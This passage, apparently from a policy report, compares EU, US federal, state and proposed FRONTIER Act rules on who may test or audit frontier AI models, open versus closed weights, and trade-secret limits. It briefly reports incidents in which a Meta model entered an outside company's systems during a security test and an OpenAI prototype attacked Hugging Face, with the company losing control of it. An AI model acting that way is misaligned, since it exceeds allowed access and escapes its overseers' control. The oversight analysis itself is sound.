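The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties did (Enterprise DNA, 2026). It can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model, but this would do little about weights that people have already downloaded.

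The 2025 code of practice is voluntary, but signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test any model with systemic risk before releasing it. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they search early for evaluators and can't find any. Under the code, evaluation teams should have adequate access, which may include activations, gradients and the version with the fewest safeguards.

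Signatories also agree that, after releasing a model, they will give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the strongest released version, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They can provide this access through an interface, on their own premises or by publishing the weights. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and publish what they find. That promise would ease some of the pressure METR felt when drafting its report on OpenAI. However, the developer still sets the criteria for choosing evaluators and initially decides what access is adequate. Meta refused to sign the code, so it has to show compliance another way.

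### The American testing framework

American federal policy relies on voluntary cooperation and focuses on cyberattacks. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It requires agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

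Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence, and it doesn't mention open weights.

The framework that officials showed to companies on 4 August excludes open models. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which cited several people briefed on the meetings, it defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. It doesn't clearly define either of the last two terms. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, also reported that open-weight models were exempt, but added that officials were considering including them.

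Outsiders can't check these accounts against the framework itself. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

The results will also be hard to interpret. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that customers won't know which tests a model took, what counted as a pass or how it compared with other models. CAISI, by contrast, downloaded GLM-5.2 after its release and published a detailed assessment. The public may therefore learn more from a federal test of an open model outside the framework than from one of a closed model inside it.

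### Who gains from the exclusion

A closed developer that joins the White House framework may have to wait a month to release a model, while an open-weight rival can release its model at once. *White House AI Framework Excludes Open-Weight Models From Federal Security Review* (Park, 2026) argues that this gives open-weight developers a structural advantage. If the closed developer is four months ahead, a 30-day delay uses up about a quarter of its lead. The loss is smaller if it would have spent that month on its own tests anyway.

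Park overstates the burden by treating a voluntary review as mandatory. But Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, calls the framework "voluntary in name only" because the government could threaten an uncooperative company with export controls. Such controls forced Anthropic's models offline in June, so companies have reason to take the threat seriously.

The secrecy helps large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the companies that have read the rules are large, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Exclusion from the framework probably helps open-weight developers now. But if the government later extends it to open models, their developers will have to prepare for rules that their largest competitors have known for months, which could hurt the small ones.

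### Whether to test open models too

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) opposes a general ban on open models but argues that the government should review them like closed ones. Its best example is Meta's Muse Spark. In August, Meta disclosed that the closed version 1.1 had entered an outside company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in excusing that version from the same tests just because anyone will be able to download it.

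*Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article, makes the opposing case that open and closed models have different life cycles and security properties, so putting both through the same checks would create paperwork without providing equal protection. The differences are real, but they strengthen the case for testing open models before release, since nobody can recall published weights.

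Another objection is that such tests are pointless because users can remove an open model's safeguards. One answer is to test open models with their safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This is better than MacCarthy's reply that people can also get round a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning or distilling it. That reply is weak because a closed developer can watch what customers do through its fine-tuning service and stop them, and a distilled copy may be less capable than the original.

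MacCarthy accepts that a review needs consequences, so the government would have to ban open models that fail it. Critics say a ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy compares this to an argument against gun control and points out that most people get large models from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and American law can reach both. This is a fair point about a model the size of GLM-5.3, which needs data-centre hardware, but it is much less persuasive for models that fit on a personal computer or for attackers who rent servers abroad. MacCarthy proposes cooperation with China to deal with attackers who use foreign servers.

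### What state laws and the FRONTIER Act would show outsiders

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers open and closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Developers must publish a report when they release a new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, including how far outside evaluators took part. They can redact trade secrets and security details. The state's emergency services office receives incident reports and summaries of the risks from models that a company uses internally, but the public doesn't see these. SB 53 gives outside auditors no right to inspect a model.

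New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, will similarly require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Illinois lawmakers went further with SB 315, which requires independent audits. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes that requirement as the measure's main distinguishing feature.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would make outside audits a national requirement. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill has three tiers, each of which adds to the duties of the one before:

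| Developer | Who qualifies | What outsiders would get |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | A public report on each new model |
| Large frontier | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | A public safety framework; a yearly audit of whether the company follows it |
| Very large frontier | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

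Auditors and verifiers would have a right to see unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems, as far as reasonably necessary. A company could make the yearly auditors work on its premises and forbid them to copy documents or take notes. It could impose only "narrowly tailored" restrictions on the licensed verifiers. The verifiers would have to describe any serious limit on their access in their reports. The public would get redacted versions of both the auditors' and the verifiers' reports.

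The bill has no exemption for open-weight models. A developer that sold access to a model and later published its weights, as Meta did with Muse Spark, might have to issue a new report, because the bill lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification".

The bill also does not say outright that auditors may examine weights. It mentions weights in another provision, which bars states from requiring developers to give auditors access to "model weights, training data, source code" for work on catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) identifies the laws in California, New York and Illinois as the kind this provision targets. If the bill passed, a state that thought federal auditors had too little inside access could not require more. Federal regulators could settle whether auditors may examine weights by stating in the assessment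 rules that "systems" include them.

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face became public a few days before the bill appeared. Erin Houchin, one of the sponsors, said such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill would have given OpenAI 72 hours to report the incident once the company had good reason to believe it had lost control of a model. But the report would have gone in confidence to a Commerce Department official, and Congress would have received only anonymous, combined figures in a yearly report.

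The licensed verifier would have been more useful. Its work would have covered models that only employees use, such as the prototype behind most of the attack. If OpenAI had limited the verifier's inquiry to seven agreed questions, those limits would have appeared in the verifier's report. OpenAI would still have chosen and paid the verifier, but the government could have revoked the verifier's licence if it lost its independence.

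### Trade agreements and trade secrets

Some trade agreements bar governments from demanding foreign companies' source code. Under Article 19.16 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), none of the three countries can require access to source code owned by a company from another member, or to an "algorithm expressed in that source code", as a condition of selling the software. The EU-UK trade agreement has a similar clause, and so does the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement, but only for mass-market software.

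These clauses leave room for confidential inspection. USMCA lets a regulator or court demand source code for a specific investigation, inspection or legal case if it protects the code from unauthorised disclosure. The EU–UK agreement makes exceptions for courts, competition authorities and regulators protecting users' safety online. None of these exceptions would easily cover an order to publish the code.

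It is less clear that the clauses protect weights. Weights are numbers produced by training, not code written by programmers, and developers usually store them in a separate file. On an ordinary reading, the clauses cover the program that runs a model but not its weights. A developer could argue that the program and the weights together form the "algorithm", because neither is useful without the other. However, USMCA protects only algorithms expressed in source code, and weights are not expressed that way. No trade tribunal seems to have ruled on the question.

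The clauses also protect only companies from another member country. They wouldn't stop the United States from making American developers publish. The United States and the EU appear to have no such clause that OpenAI could use against the AI Act. In 2023 the American government withdrew its support for a source-code clause in talks at the World Trade Organization, saying that Congress needed room to regulate technology companies.

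The US Constitution may be a bigger obstacle to compulsory publication. It requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property, and American courts treat trade secrets as property. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of cigarette brands. A developer whose secret weights cost billions to produce could make a similar claim. A confidential audit is easier to defend because the weights stay secret and keep their value.

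### One model under four sets of conditions

Suppose an American company with annual revenue of $8 billion trains a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which is 30 times the EU threshold and three times the Californian one. The company has signed the EU code of practice and sells the model in the EU and California. The table shows who may inspect what under the rules in force, depending on whether the company publishes the weights.

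| Situation | The public | Outside auditors | Authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, open | The weights; a summary of training content | Anyone can test a copy; chosen evaluators can also get the version with the fewest safeguards | The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate the model and ask for source code |
| EU, closed | Ordinary customer access; a summary of training content | Chosen evaluators get the access that the code calls for | The same as for the open model |
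| US, open | The weights; a safety framework and a report on the model | Anyone can test a copy, but nobody has a right to see unpublished material | No review before release under the federal framework; CAISI can test a copy afterwards; California receives incident reports and summaries of internal risks |
| US, closed | Ordinary customer access; a safety framework and a report on the model | By invitation only | Federal testers can have up to 30 days if the company agrees; California receives the same information as for the open model |

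Publishing the weights doesn't reduce the company's duties to European authorities, because those duties depend on how capable the model is. Under the American framework, however, the company can avoid the federal review by publishing the weights. If the FRONTIER Act passed and the company's AI spending exceeded $10 billion over three years, a licensed verifier would have access in the United States whether or not the company published the weights.

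Public documents are easier to use from abroad than rights of access. An American researcher can read the summary that a company publishes for the EU, and a European can download weights released in California. But if the model is closed, the American researcher can't use the AI Office's powers or see what the office learns.

The differences between the four cases hardly matter for an audit of hiring bias, which needs only queries to the model. Someone who suspects a hidden behaviour can fine-tune the open model without permission, but can fine-tune the closed one only if the company chooses them as an evaluator. To learn why the behaviour arose, researchers would need the training data, which the company doesn't have to give them in any of the four cases. In the two European cases, the AI Office could probably demand information about that data, but it would have to keep the company's secrets.
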